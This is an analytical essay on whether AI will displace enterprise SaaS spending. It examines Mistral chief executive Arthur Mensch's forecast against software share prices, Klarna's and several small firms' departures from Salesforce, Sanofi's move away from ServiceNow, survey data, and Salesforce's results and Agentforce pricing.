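By late November, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had risen 72% and 89% for the year, while Adobe's had fallen more than 30% and Intuit's 58%. Cailianshe's *美股AI风向变了* (2026) reported that few software companies were selling new shares, which a Barclays banker took as a sign that confidence had not fully returned. Salesforce shares fell 10% in early December after the company reported its results, according to Jadeja's *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year* (2026).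 Its quarterly revenue had risen 13%, but it forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026).

### Reading the forecast in a share price

Mensch did not say when AI would replace the software, and the timing greatly affects what a share should be worth. Suppose investors became certain that the vendor in the example would permanently lose half its cash flow. The vendor's value today would fall by 46% if the loss came after two years, and by 31% if it came after ten.

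The software index fell 26% at its worst, but we can't tell from the price alone which of several expectations explains the fall. A 57% chance of the two-year loss would produce that figure, and so would an 83% chance of the ten-year loss, or a much milder change that was certain to happen, with growth slowing from 5% to 3.2% and no sudden loss.

The October share prices are still some evidence of what investors expected. Investors are unlikely to have paid more for the shares than at New Year if they believed that most spending on SaaS would soon leave the vendors. They had come to doubt that AI would replace SaaS quickly and widely. They could still have expected the slower shift in which vendors sell the AI themselves, since the vendors' shareholders would then keep much of the money.

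Even this applies only loosely to the products Mensch was talking about. IGV's largest holdings include Microsoft, which has many other sources of revenue, and security companies did well partly because AI makes hacking easier. A purchasing application could lose half its customers without moving the fund's price. Many software companies also have no public share price, because private equity firms have spent up to a trillion dollars buying them over the past decade, according to a Financial Times report that Evans cites.

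Ehsan suggests watching seat counts and net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier. If the valve manufacturer cuts its bill from €120,000 to €30,000, the vendor's retention on that account is 25%, regardless of its share price.

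## Klarna, Sanofi and small firms that replaced vendor software

While investors in February 2026 were guessing what software customers would do, a few customers had already acted. The best known was Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company. ITPro mentioned it alongside Mensch's forecast as a firm that had replaced vendors' products with its own systems, built with AI, but Klarna's later account is more complicated.

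### Klarna leaves Salesforce and Workday

In late August 2024, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, confirmed on a conference call that the company was giving up Salesforce and Workday, according to ITPro's *How is he doing this?*. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which records a company's customers and what its staff have sold or promised them. Workday sells human resources software. Companies commonly use both as systems of record, the category Mensch later exempted from his forecast. Siemiatkowski said Klarna wanted to consolidate its SaaS providers and had used AI to build its own more agile systems.

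Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, objected at a press briefing a few weeks later. He asked where Klarna now kept its data, how it complied with regulations, and "What is his institutional memory?" He seems to have meant the record of a company's employees, customers and past transactions. The Letter Two's *Marc Benioff Questions Klarna's Decision to Drop Salesforce, Workday for AI* (2024) has a longer version of his remarks, in which he gave the Royal Bank of Canada as an example. The bank has at least 20,000 salespeople on Salesforce, has to follow government rules on identifying its customers, and lets only certain employees see a customer's balance.

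Benioff had a strong interest in making Klarna's plan look reckless, because he was days away from presenting Agentforce, Salesforce's own AI agents, at the company's annual conference. But any replacement for a CRM does need a history of each customer and rules about who may read it, and a language model doesn't provide these.

Klarna gave a partial answer in December. *Klarna Didn't Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI* (Mitchell, 2024) reported that the company was using Deel, another SaaS product, for human resources. For its CRM, Klarna had combined its own software with tools from other vendors it didn't name. It also kept Slack, Salesforce's messaging service. A spokesperson said Klarna had "solved for the data management aspects raised by Marc" but would not explain how in each case.

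In 2025, ITPro quoted Siemiatkowski as saying, "We did not replace SaaS with an LLM", or large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Klarna had connected its scattered data in an internal system, using Neo4j, a database that stores records as a network of linked items, "and other things". He called the loss of many SaaS products a "side consequence" of that work. He did not think it meant the end of Salesforce, or that other firms were likely to do the same. Klarna therefore still keeps its institutional memory in a database, which it now has to maintain itself.

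AI may have had even less to do with the decision than this suggests. *Build vs Buy*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, cites a 2022 transcript from Freshworks, which sells competing customer software, as evidence that Klarna had chosen to leave Salesforce years earlier. It adds that Klarna already used Deel for payroll and most of its human resources work, and that looking like a leader in AI might help the valuation of a company preparing to go public.

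Klarna published no figure for the saving in any of these accounts, and a figure would be hard to interpret because its workforce was shrinking. Its staff fell from 5,000 to about 3,800 in the year before the announcement. If software is priced per user, that drop would reduce the bill by 24% even if the company kept every product.

On 16 February 2026, two days before Mensch spoke to CNBC, Siemiatkowski appeared on the investment podcast 20VC. According to the title of 20VC's *Is SaaS Dead*, Klarna replaced 1,500 internal SaaS products and had 7,000 employees before the cuts. That is more than one product for every five employees, so many of the products must have been small tools. The title also includes a prediction that systems of record will die, which is the opposite of Mensch's view.

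According to the episode notes for 20VC's *Klarna CEO* (2026), the real threat to SaaS is the falling cost of switching. That fits the move to Deel better than the idea that AI is replacing software. If AI makes it cheap to move a company's data between products, vendors lose customers and have to lower their prices, but much of the spending stays within SaaS. Siemiatkowski also said he had changed his mind about the speed of adoption and now expected it to take longer than people think.

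### Four small firms that left Salesforce

The clearest cancellations come from much smaller companies. In July 2026, The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* described firms that had replaced their CRM with applications they built using AI. According to 李's *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, a detailed Chinese account of that report, at least five companies with 20 to 70 employees had ended contracts with Salesforce or its rival HubSpot in the previous six months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or Replit and Lovable, which build an application from a description.

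| Firm | Staff | What it dropped | Built with | Reported saving | New running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenleaf Management, property investor | about 55 | Salesforce, and property software from Entrata and Yardi | Replit and Claude Code | about $100,000 a year | about $3,600 a year |
| Seattle Seawolves, rugby club | 70 | Salesforce and the ticketing system AXS | Claude Code | about $100,000 a year | not given |
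| Hank AI, medical software | 24 full-time | Salesforce, $40,000 a year | Claude Code | about $39,500 a year | about $500 a year, expected |
| Atonom, AI agents for sales and support | 45 | Salesforce, $40,000 a year | Lovable | about $38,800 a year | $1,200 a year, expected |

All the figures come from the companies themselves, and the savings for Hank AI and Atonom are the price of the old contract minus the expected running cost of the replacement. Both firms dropped their contracts in January 2026, so they had about six months' experience when The Information wrote about them.

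These firms replaced the kind of product that Mensch said would not change. They could because they needed so little from it. Dave Codrea, the partner who runs Greenleaf, said in *Greenleaf Replaces Salesforce with Custom CRM Built in 25 Hours*, a customer story promoting Replit, that he only had to track whom the firm had spoken to and who was on its distribution list. Greenleaf also had less use than most companies for a long customer history, because it changes the kind of property it buys about every two years, and most of its customers change as a result.

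According to the same story, Greenleaf left Salesforce without AI. It had already gone back to Google spreadsheets, to the annoyance of its staff, when Codrea built the application that replaced the spreadsheets. The application may well have made the saving last, because Greenleaf might otherwise have returned to a paid CRM.

Atonom had also considered spreadsheets. According to Lovable, its head of finance and legal built a working prototype in three hours. After he showed it to the sales team and began collecting feedback, everyone suddenly stopped logging in to Salesforce. The new application records leads, tracks each possible sale and produces the dashboards for the weekly sales meeting. Atonom then connected it to its own product, an AI agent that calls new leads. The company also wanted to switch because it felt awkward telling customers to use more AI agents while it still relied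 on Salesforce.

Oplign, which makes a tool for managing job pipelines, instead moved from HubSpot to an open-source CRM over a weekend with Claude's help. Its co-founder said the new product had about 90% of the features and cost less than 5% as much each month, according to *Salesforce SMB Customers Switch to Vibe-Coded CRMs* (Semjonova, 2026). Because the CRM already existed and was free, Oplign used AI only to install and run it, work that had previously been a good reason to pay a vendor.

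The largest contract of this kind belonged to Curative, an American health insurer. Its founder, Fred Turner, said on 20VC that the company had built a CRM in two months and eliminated a $600,000 Salesforce bill, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce. When asked about upkeep, Turner agreed it was "definitely one of the most challenging pieces", but thought the effort was worthwhile for most businesses of a reasonable size.

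### Whether the savings count staff time

The running costs in the table can include very little staff time. At $75 an hour, Greenleaf's $300 a month would buy four hours of work and leave nothing for hosting or AI tools. Hank AI's $500 a year would buy less than seven hours.

Counting the time spent building the application would change little for most of these firms. Codrea spent about 25 hours and $150 to $200 on Greenleaf's CRM. Even if his time is worth $200 an hour, that is a one-time cost of about $5,000. Upkeep could matter more, but if an engineer costs Hank AI $100 an hour, the company loses money on the change only if upkeep takes more than 395 hours a year, or about one working day a week.

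The Seawolves' project looks more expensive. Four engineers worked on it for four months, according to 李. If they did nothing else and each cost the club $10,000 a month, the application would have cost $160,000 to build, which is 19 months of savings. EMARKETER's *Custom AI-coded apps help small firms trim SaaS expenses* reported that the club's Anthropic bill also rose, although its owner, Adrian Balfour, said that "the cost benefit is still much better". Balfour added that revenue had risen about 25% since the season began in March. A rugby club's revenue also depends on results, opponents and ticket prices, so the increase is weak evidence about the software.

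Counting staff time can also make the saving larger. Greenleaf had employed one person full-time, and paid an outside consultant, to look after its Salesforce account. Atonom got rid of a dedicated CRM administrator. Bobby Mukherjee, who runs the IT consultancy Loka, told The Information that the true cost of enterprise software is typically four times its advertised price. On that estimate, Atonom's $40,000 contract cost $160,000 a year. Codrea's $100,000 might cover only subscriptions, or it might also include the salary and the consultant's fees, in which case Greenleaf saved much less on software.

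The earlier illustrative calculation for 50 users favoured buying because it allowed $130,000 a year for upkeep. The small firms report a tiny fraction of that, partly because somebody maintains the software alongside another job. At Atonom, the head of finance runs the CRM "on his spare time", which works as long as he stays and the application remains simple. Atonom had also been paying more for vendor software, at least $1,300 a year per person by Lovable's count of 25 to 30 people, compared with $720 in the calculation.

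### Sanofi moves work away from ServiceNow

Together, the four firms in the table save about $280,000 a year. Sanofi, a French drug maker with about 75,000 employees, hopes to save at least $10 million. Its chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, is reducing the company's use of ServiceNow, whose software handles internal requests, such as an employee's report of a broken laptop.

Sanofi is building AI agents with Claude Code and Cursor, another AI coding tool. It runs them with software from Elementum, a Utah start-up, using data it keeps on Snowflake, a data platform. Sanofi aims to move 80% of the work that ServiceNow, other software and outside contractors now handle. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* described this as an 80% cut in Sanofi's use of ServiceNow, but Sanofi could get a long way towards its target by taking work from contractors while keeping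 much of its ServiceNow subscription. Payments to contractors aren't spending on SaaS, so only part of the $10 million would count towards Mensch's forecast.

Sanofi told The Information that it had already "saved millions of dollars this year" by using ServiceNow less, according to Semjonova. The $10 million is still a target, and a modest one for a company of this size, at about $133 per employee per year.

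Other vendors gain from the change. Snowflake calls Elementum "the AI-native replacement for legacy SaaS", and Sanofi's new workflows run directly on Snowflake's platform. Sanofi's own teams build the agents, but the company will depend on Elementum and Snowflake to keep them running, and on its coding tool vendors to change them. Its savings will depend on what all these vendors charge, both now and at renewal.

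Frenehard explained the plan in June in Computer Weekly's *Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer, Sanofi*. Sanofi has about 2,500 systems, and employees have to move between many of them to finish a task. An AI service called Concierge now sits on top of these systems, and 65,000 employees use it each month. "Staff no longer interact with a system of record," Frenehard said, though the systems of record remain underneath. He considers custom software hard to write, and said Sanofi instead creates "custom workflows, which are much easier to build".

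This is very close to what Mensch described in New Delhi, including the condition about infrastructure. Sanofi had grown through 53 years of acquisitions, which Frenehard said it never integrated successfully, and different parts of the company kept data under different names. It had been using Snowflake for more than five years by the time of the interview, and it has 150 people in internal units that build digital products. Sanofi also cleaned up its existing human resources system for AI agents to work on, according to the headline of LeMagIT's *Sanofi nettoie son SIRH pour y lâcher ses agents IA*.

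Frenehard admitted to The Information that the change had met considerable resistance within his own team. People who have spent years learning to configure ServiceNow may reasonably worry about their jobs. They also know which unwritten rules the new agents must follow.

Vendors can resist too. ServiceNow, SAP and Workday have introduced controls that make outside AI agents use a metered connection to reach customer data, according to PYMNTS. If Sanofi's agents need records that remain in ServiceNow, Sanofi could end up paying each time they access them. Keeping the data on its own platform avoids that charge, which helps explain why Frenehard complained, in Snowflake's announcement, about moving data through expensive software "just to access our own data".

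### Companies that stayed, and one that came back

Engine, a business travel company with about 1,000 employees, has used Salesforce for nearly ten years. Demetri Salvaggio, an executive there, estimated that leaving would take at least a year and said Engine had no plan to do so. Over time, companies add their own rules to Salesforce for products, prices and promises to customers, and many large companies employ teams to maintain them. Leaving would be harder for Engine than for Greenleaf, which had only a contact list, because Engine would have to rebuild these rules.

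Mukherjee usually advises Loka's clients to keep their existing software and build on top of it, because replacing it is slow and takes engineers away from work that sets the business apart. But a few of his clients have cut their annual software costs by 40% to 80% with their own applications. Semjonova and PYMNTS both attribute that range to the small firms in The Information's report, while 李 attributes it to Loka's clients. 李's account is more plausible, because the small firms Hank AI and Atonom expected to cut the cost of their contracts by more than 95%.

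ServiceNow reported that customers renewed 97% of contracts in the first quarter of 2026, about the same as in recent quarters. This is good evidence against a rush of cancellations but weaker evidence against what Sanofi is doing, because a much smaller contract may still count as a renewal. Some large companies have also begun asking traditional vendors for shorter contracts or better terms while they spend more on AI suppliers. *Vendors aren't losing sleep over vibe-coding — yet* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that AI-coded applications had had little effect on accounting software vendors by July.

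None of these accounts describes a company that built its own replacement with AI and then went back to the vendor. Most of the replacements were too new for that, and companies rarely publicize their failures. The nearest case is Feazel, an American roofing company that left Salesforce in 2023, after nearly a decade, for another vendor's platform with stronger accounting, and returned in 2024. Salesforce's *Premier Service Is the Growth Strategy* says that sales staff had lost track of possible deals, project managers had gone back to spreadsheets, and routine reports took longer.

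Feazel didn't leave Salesforce because of AI, and Salesforce uses the story as marketing. But a company that built its own CRM would be just as likely to have Feazel's problems. Feazel's managers chose the new platform to suit the accounts department, and the losses appeared among salespeople and roofers, whose needs the managers had apparently underestimated. Atonom's finance chief avoided this by getting the sales team's comments on a prototype before the company gave up its contract.

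### What buyers tell surveys

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, run from 4 May to 8 June. Among respondents whose organisations regularly use AI, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. The share was 41% in technology companies, 27% in advanced manufacturing and 19% in insurance. Some industry groups are small. For example, the 39% for healthcare providers and insurers comes from 47 people.

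Suppose the valve manufacturer wants a page that rates its suppliers. Its purchasing vendor offers one for an extra €5 a seat, but an engineer builds it with Claude Code instead. The manufacturer now belongs in McKinsey's 32%, but the vendor has lost only a potential sale, because the manufacturer still pays its €120,000 subscription. CIO Dive described the finding as companies using coding tools "to replace some of their software purchases", which a reader could easily take to mean cancellations. Mensch's forecast is about software that companies already buy, so the 32% supports it only indirectly, by showing that many companies now see building as a realistic choice.

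Companies that get the most from AI build their own software more often. McKinsey classes 6% of respondents as high performers, meaning that they credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and say it has brought significant value. Nearly half of this group had passed up a software purchase, compared with 31% of the others. High performers were also about three times as likely as the others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents.

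The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed 534 senior leaders in the United States between 24 April and 17 May. Among those whose organisations were investing in AI, 87% said they had fully deployed or were piloting programmes to develop AI-built software for internal use. The figure doesn't separate full deployments from pilots, and companies usually keep paying for the old product during a pilot. An internal application also may not replace a vendor's product. In the same group, 72% reported problems that were slowing this work, and about a third named employees' unapproved software, regulation or security as obstacles.

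EY and McKinsey don't sell the software that companies would replace, but both earn money by advising companies on AI. EY's respondents also seem unusually enthusiastic. Of those investing in AI, 98% reported a positive return, whereas only 37% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit. The surveys asked different questions, but senior executives have reason to rate projects they approved favorably.

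Retool, which sells a platform for building internal tools, asked more directly about replacement. It found that 35% of enterprises had replaced at least one SaaS tool with a custom-built alternative, and 78% planned to build more in 2026, according to PYMNTS. The 35% figure is the closest to a count of cancellations, but Retool benefits if companies believe that others are leaving their vendors. The figure also counts any company that replaced even one tool, which would be one in 2,500 at a company with as many systems as Sanofi.

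Survey answers about the future are less reliable. In EY's survey, 82% of leaders at organisations investing in AI expected seat pricing to become less relevant in their industry within five years. A year earlier, 18% had planned to commit at least half of their total budget to AI by 2026, but only 3% had done so. McKinsey found a similar gap for jobs. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. If plans to replace software turn out the same way, fewer than half of the companies that announce them will carry them out within a year.

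The research firm Gartner estimates that AI agents could put $234 billion of spending on enterprise applications at risk by 2030, or about 20% of all enterprise SaaS spending. Even if vendors lost all of that, the loss would fall well short of Mensch's "more than half", although he set no date and the losses could continue after 2030.

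## Salesforce's results since the forecast

Klarna, Curative and the small firms all left Salesforce. But the four firms in the earlier table together save only about $280,000 a year, an amount Salesforce takes in roughly every three minutes. If customers are moving their spending as Mensch predicted, Salesforce's accounts should eventually show it.

### Growth with and without the companies it bought

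Salesforce's revenue was $11.63 billion in the quarter to 31 October 2026, 13% more than a year earlier and above the $11.47 billion analysts expected, Wheatley reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce had bought, contributed $470 million of this, according to Xinhua.

Salesforce completed that purchase just after the same quarter of 2025 ended, so that quarter's revenue of $10.26 billion (Constellation Research, *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge*, 2025) includes nothing from Informatica. Without the $470 million, revenue grew by 8.8%.

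Two smaller purchases also added to growth. They were Fin, a customer service company, and Contentful, which makes software for managing website content. In August, Salesforce (2026) expected to complete both deals within weeks and to receive about $200 million in revenue from the two companies in the fiscal year to 31 January 2027. If a third of that revenue came in by the end of October, growth without any of the three companies was about 8%.

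The table makes the same adjustment for other quarters. The figures in the last column are estimates.

| Quarter ending | Reported growth | Growth without recent purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 9% | 9% |
| 31 July 2026 | 11% | about 6.5% |
| 31 October 2026 | 13% | about 8% |
| 31 January 2027 (company forecast) | 8% to 10% | about 7% to 8.5% |

Before Mensch made his forecast, Salesforce was growing at 9% a year. Its growth had slowed by the summer of 2026 but then recovered to nearly the old rate, and customers as a group still pay it more each year.

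Most of the sharp slowdown from 13% in the forecast for the quarter to January comes from comparing it with a year-earlier quarter that already included Informatica's revenue. Salesforce had expected Informatica to add about three percentage points to growth in the year-earlier quarter. Salesforce didn't own Informatica for the first weeks of that quarter, so the purchase still adds a little to the 2027 figure.

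Analysts had expected revenue of $12.34 billion, about 1% above the middle of Salesforce's guidance range of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion. Salesforce blamed exchange rates for about $50 million, which could explain at most two fifths of the gap. The shares fell by more than 10%. Such a large drop after a 1% shortfall suggests that investors also lowered their expectations for later years.

Net income fell by 2.5%, but earnings per share rose by 13% because Salesforce had spent $25 billion buying back its own shares and had 14% fewer outstanding. Operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 21.3% to 22.8%. If Salesforce were keeping customers only by giving large discounts, its margin would probably have fallen, although cost cuts elsewhere can offset discounts for a while.

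### Why revenue reacts late

A customer that decides to leave usually has to wait until its contract ends. Investors therefore also look at remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue that the vendor has not yet earned. If the valve manufacturer signs a three-year contract at €120,000 a year, its vendor's obligations rise by €360,000 on the first day, and €240,000 of that remains a year later. The current portion, which the vendor expects to earn within twelve months, is €120,000 on both dates.

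At the end of October Salesforce had $65.3 billion of these obligations, 10% more than a year earlier. The current portion rose 14% to $33.6 billion, according to 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's filing. Informatica's contracts raised both figures. Salesforce expects growth in the current portion to slow to 9% by January, when both years' figures will include Informatica. Analysts had expected 11% growth.

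Salesforce (2025) reported a total of $59.5 billion a year earlier, of which $29.4 billion was current. The remainder, revenue due more than twelve months ahead, has since grown from $30.1 billion to $31.7 billion, or only about 5%. Benioff told analysts that the company had "extended contract duration across all segments and types of contracts". Longer contracts should make the distant portion grow faster than the current one, but it grew more slowly. Longer contracts and slower growth can both be true if the new contracts are longer while a large stock of old ones runs down. Even so, the figures give little support to the idea that customers are committing much further ahead.

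The delay limits what eight months of results can prove. If every customer had a three-year contract and the contracts expired evenly over time, just under a quarter of them would have come up for renewal between Mensch's forecast and the end of October. If all of those customers had halved their bills, Salesforce's revenue would have been about 12% lower than otherwise. Salesforce is growing at 8%, so it has clearly not lost anywhere near that much. But if only one in ten of the renewing customers had halved its bill, the loss would be just over 1% of revenue, which ordinary price rises could offset.

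### How much of the growth comes from AI

Salesforce sells Agentforce agents and Data 360, which combines a customer's data so that agents and staff can use it. In August Salesforce reported annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of active subscriptions, of nearly $3.9 billion for the two products. Agentforce accounted for more than $1.5 billion, up over 240% in a year. The company expected total revenue of about $46 billion for the fiscal year, so Agentforce was about 3% of the business and the two products together were about 8%.

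Sales of Salesforce's older products do not appear to have fallen, based on a rough calculation from those figures. Agentforce's recurring revenue rose by a little over $1 billion in a year. Salesforce's annualised revenue for the quarter to July, excluding Informatica, was about $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Excluding Agentforce too, revenue grew by about 4%, and without Data 360 as well it was roughly flat. Both results are approximate because recurring revenue and quarterly revenue are different measures.

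Agentforce's growth may be partly due to a change in what Salesforce counts. Starting with the quarter that ended in July, Salesforce counted more under the Agentforce name, including Slackbot (the assistant in Slack) and Headless 360. A customer that already paid for one of these could have added to Agentforce's total without buying anything new.

In December Salesforce stopped reporting Agentforce revenue, as Jadeja pointed out in *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders* (2026). It did report that its agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter to October, compared with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). In August Salesforce had reported 3.2 billion tasks for the quarter to July. If the 4 billion refers to the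 same quarter, the new method counts 25% more tasks for the same work.

A count of tasks can't replace a revenue figure, because customers may pay a lot for one task and nothing for another. Companies rarely stop reporting a number that makes them look good, so Jadeja is right to ask whether Agentforce has slowed. But the reason may be innocent. Salesforce now includes agents in its more expensive sales and service subscriptions, and deciding how much of the subscription price to credit to the agent is partly guesswork.

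### Charging for work that employees no longer do

Benioff described the seats that customers buy for their employees as "durable", but Salesforce's pricing suggests he is hedging. By late 2025 customers could pay for agents by the seat, by the conversation or with Flex Credits, which they use up as the agents work, according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*. A company with a fluctuating workforce might prefer credits. Others chose seats so they would know the bill in advance, and per-seat sales of Agentforce and the data product had doubled in a year.

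Salesforce was still selling seats in 2026. In the quarter to July, bookings for two premium products, Agentforce One Edition and Agentforce for Apps, more than doubled from the previous quarter. Both products add agents to Salesforce's sales and service software. Many Salesforce customers have so far agreed to pay more for a seat that includes an agent.

That approach has a limit, because a purchasing manager would notice a large increase in the price per seat. If the valve manufacturer cuts its seats from 200 to 50, its vendor has to charge €200 a month for each remaining seat, instead of €50, to collect the same €120,000 a year. Charging for each piece of work avoids the problem, but the manufacturer can no longer predict its bill. Like Salesforce, Microsoft has avoided choosing between the two and sells its AI tools both by licence and by metered use.

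Salesforce has also made its software usable from other companies' AI products. In December it launched ChatGPTforce, a plug-in that lets a salesperson prepare for a meeting or update a list of possible deals by talking to ChatGPT. It had already built similar connections for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Desiree Motamedi, who heads Salesforce's product marketing, said that a customer's existing permissions, workflows and controls continue to apply. Keeping these would save the customer some of the slowest work in building its own application.

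In August Benioff said that agents' requests to Salesforce had increased sixfold, as Millward reported in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* (2026). The figure covers requests made through typed commands and through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other programs. Benioff took the increase as proof that AI models depend on CRM software. It is good evidence that agents need the customer records, but weaker evidence that customers need Salesforce's screens, because agents make these requests without opening a screen.

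A salesperson who works entirely in ChatGPT uses Salesforce as little more than a system of record, which is close to what Mensch described. Salesforce would keep the customer, but its income would depend on what it could charge for the records and rules alone.

Salesforce is also buying businesses that automate work with AI. It completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin during the quarter. It also agreed to buy Braze, which makes marketing software, for about $5.6 billion and Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion. The three deals total about $11.9 billion, roughly a quarter of Salesforce's yearly revenue.

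Fin and Cresta could reduce demand for one of Salesforce's main products. If AI answers half of a retailer's customer questions, the retailer needs fewer support staff and so fewer seats of Salesforce's service software. Salesforce can't prevent that by refusing to sell such tools, because the retailer can buy them elsewhere, but it can at least earn money from the change by owning them. The purchases will also raise reported growth in 2027, so anyone testing Mensch's forecast will have to subtract their contribution, as with Informatica.

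### What "more than half" requires

Salesforce is a small part of the market, with current yearly revenue equal to about 4% of enterprise SaaS spending. Gartner considers $234 billion of that spending, about a fifth, to be at risk from agents, which implies a total of about $1.17 trillion. ServiceNow's 97% renewal rate and the rise in analysts' profit forecasts for the whole software sector also suggest that vendors are doing well. But a few large vendors could do well while hundreds of smaller ones, such as the maker of the valve manufacturer's purchasing application, lose their customers.

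Mensch's exemption for systems of record makes his forecast more demanding than it sounds. Let *r* be the share of SaaS spending that goes to systems of record, and let *f* be the fraction of all other spending that shifts to AI. The amount that shifts, as a share of the total, is *f* × (1 − *r*). For this to exceed one half,

*f* > 0.5 ÷ (1 − *r*)

If systems of record take 30% of spending, *f* must be more than 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%. At 40%, it must be more than 83%. At 50% or more, as at the valve manufacturer, the forecast can't come true.

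The exemption also affects how long the change would take. If spending on all software falls by 10% a year, it halves in 6.6 years. If spending on systems of record holds steady, spending on the rest has to fall much further for the total to halve.

| Share going to systems of record | Share of the rest that must shift | Years needed if the rest falls 10% a year | Years needed if the rest falls 20% a year |
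|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 20% | more than 62.5% | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| 30% | more than 71% | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| 40% | more than 83% | 17.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% or more | impossible | – | – |

Gartner's figure implies a slower decline than any of these cases. Even the full 20% loss over the four years to 2030 would be about 5.4% a year, and at that rate total spending would take more than twelve years to halve.

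Nobody can calculate *r* from company accounts, because vendors sell records and workflow together. Salesforce's CRM stores a customer's client list, and it also reminds salespeople to call those clients, sends discounts for approval and produces sales reports. If all of Salesforce's revenue counts as coming from systems of record, which Mensch exempted, its growth has no bearing on his forecast. If only the stored data count as a system of record, his forecast covers most of the roughly $46 billion in revenue.

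The boundary may also be less firm than Mensch suggested. If many companies can replace their records as Greenleaf and Atonom did, *r* matters less and the forecast is more likely to come true, though he would have been wrong about which software is safe.

### Whether buying the vendor's agent counts as a shift

Suppose the valve manufacturer keeps its purchasing product but cuts its seats from 200 to 50 and buys an agent from the same vendor. It now pays €30,000 for seats and €60,000 for the agent, a total of €90,000, down from €120,000. How much of its spending has shifted to AI?

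The share of the contract that has shifted to AI depends on the measure. It is 25% (€30,000) if only money that has left the vendor counts, 75% (€90,000) if all money no longer spent on seats counts, and 100% if any subscription that includes an agent counts as AI. Mensch's forecast of more than half fails at this company under the first measure and holds under the other two.

Salesforce has no net loss on the first measure, because its customers together pay it more than they did a year ago, even though some have left. On the second, Agentforce's 3% share of revenue is a rough estimate of how far the change has gone, probably too high because some customers bought agents without giving up any seats. The third can't be calculated without knowing how many customers have a subscription that includes an agent, but that share could grow very quickly, since Salesforce only has to move customers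 to a premium edition when they renew.

The third measure is a poor test because vendors are adding AI to most of their products. By that measure, the forecast would come true even if employees ignored the new features and no customers cancelled their software.

Mensch's words fit the first measure best. He talked about companies getting rid of old purchases and called their replatforming an opportunity for Mistral. A company that buys Agentforce stays on the platform it already had, and Mistral gains nothing unless Salesforce happens to use one of its models. But Mensch also said that spending would "shift" to AI, not that it would leave the vendors, which fits the second measure. That measure also reflects a real change in what customers buy, from access for their employees to work done by software.

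By the second measure, Mensch would have a realistic chance of being right about Salesforce. Agentforce would have to grow about fifteenfold to equal half of the company's current revenue. That would take about four years, until the middle of 2030, if it doubled every year. It would take just over two years at the 240% growth Salesforce reported in August, but very few products keep growing that fast once they earn billions. The agents would also have to replace seats rather than add to them. Salesforce has decided to stop publishing Agentforce revenue, which will make it harder to tell how fast Agentforce is growing.

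## The warning that three or four companies could control AI

A company that replaces its SaaS subscriptions with its own applications still needs a model to build and run them, and few companies supply the best ones. Three of the four small firms that left Salesforce built their replacements with Anthropic's Claude Code, and Sanofi uses it too. If Mensch's forecast comes true, money that now goes to many software vendors could go to a few model developers.

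### The argument of the summit speech

"We are facing too much concentration of power in artificial intelligence," Mensch told the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?* He did not want "three or four enormous companies" to own both the development of AI and its deployment. His reasoning has four steps:

1. AI will do a growing share of the work in every economy.
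2. Whoever supplies the AI can switch it off.
3. A few companies supply most of it.
4. The people and states that use AI should therefore hold the "on and off button" themselves, by running open models on local infrastructure.

Mensch also asked governments to invest in AI infrastructure and use local and regional providers, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. In France, those providers would include Mistral.

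Few people at the summit would have disputed the danger. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the audience that "democratization of AI is the only fair and safe path forward", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). OpenAI is presumably one of the three or four companies Mensch had in mind, so the disagreement is about the remedy. Others supported Mensch's remedy. Three days before his speech, Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) called for a new non-aligned movement built around open AI.

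### How much of the wage bill AI might take

On 12 May, Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he expected all of Europe to be using AI worth 10% of its wage bill, or about €1 trillion, within three to four years. In June, in *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, he put European wages at around 9 trillion and AI spending at "a little north of 1 trillion" in "the next 5 years".

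Ten per cent of 9 trillion is 0.9 trillion, slightly less than Mensch said. It matters more whether he meant a yearly sum or a five-year total. He probably meant a yearly rate that Europe would reach after about five years, because he then warned of a trade deficit of a trillion, and countries count deficits by the year. But at the May hearing he had also cited 8 trillion a year. The table compares the versions. He switches between euros and dollars, which makes little difference at this level of precision.

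| Basis | Calculation | Yearly AI spending in Europe | Share of 9 trillion in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of wages, each year | 10% × 9 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 10% |
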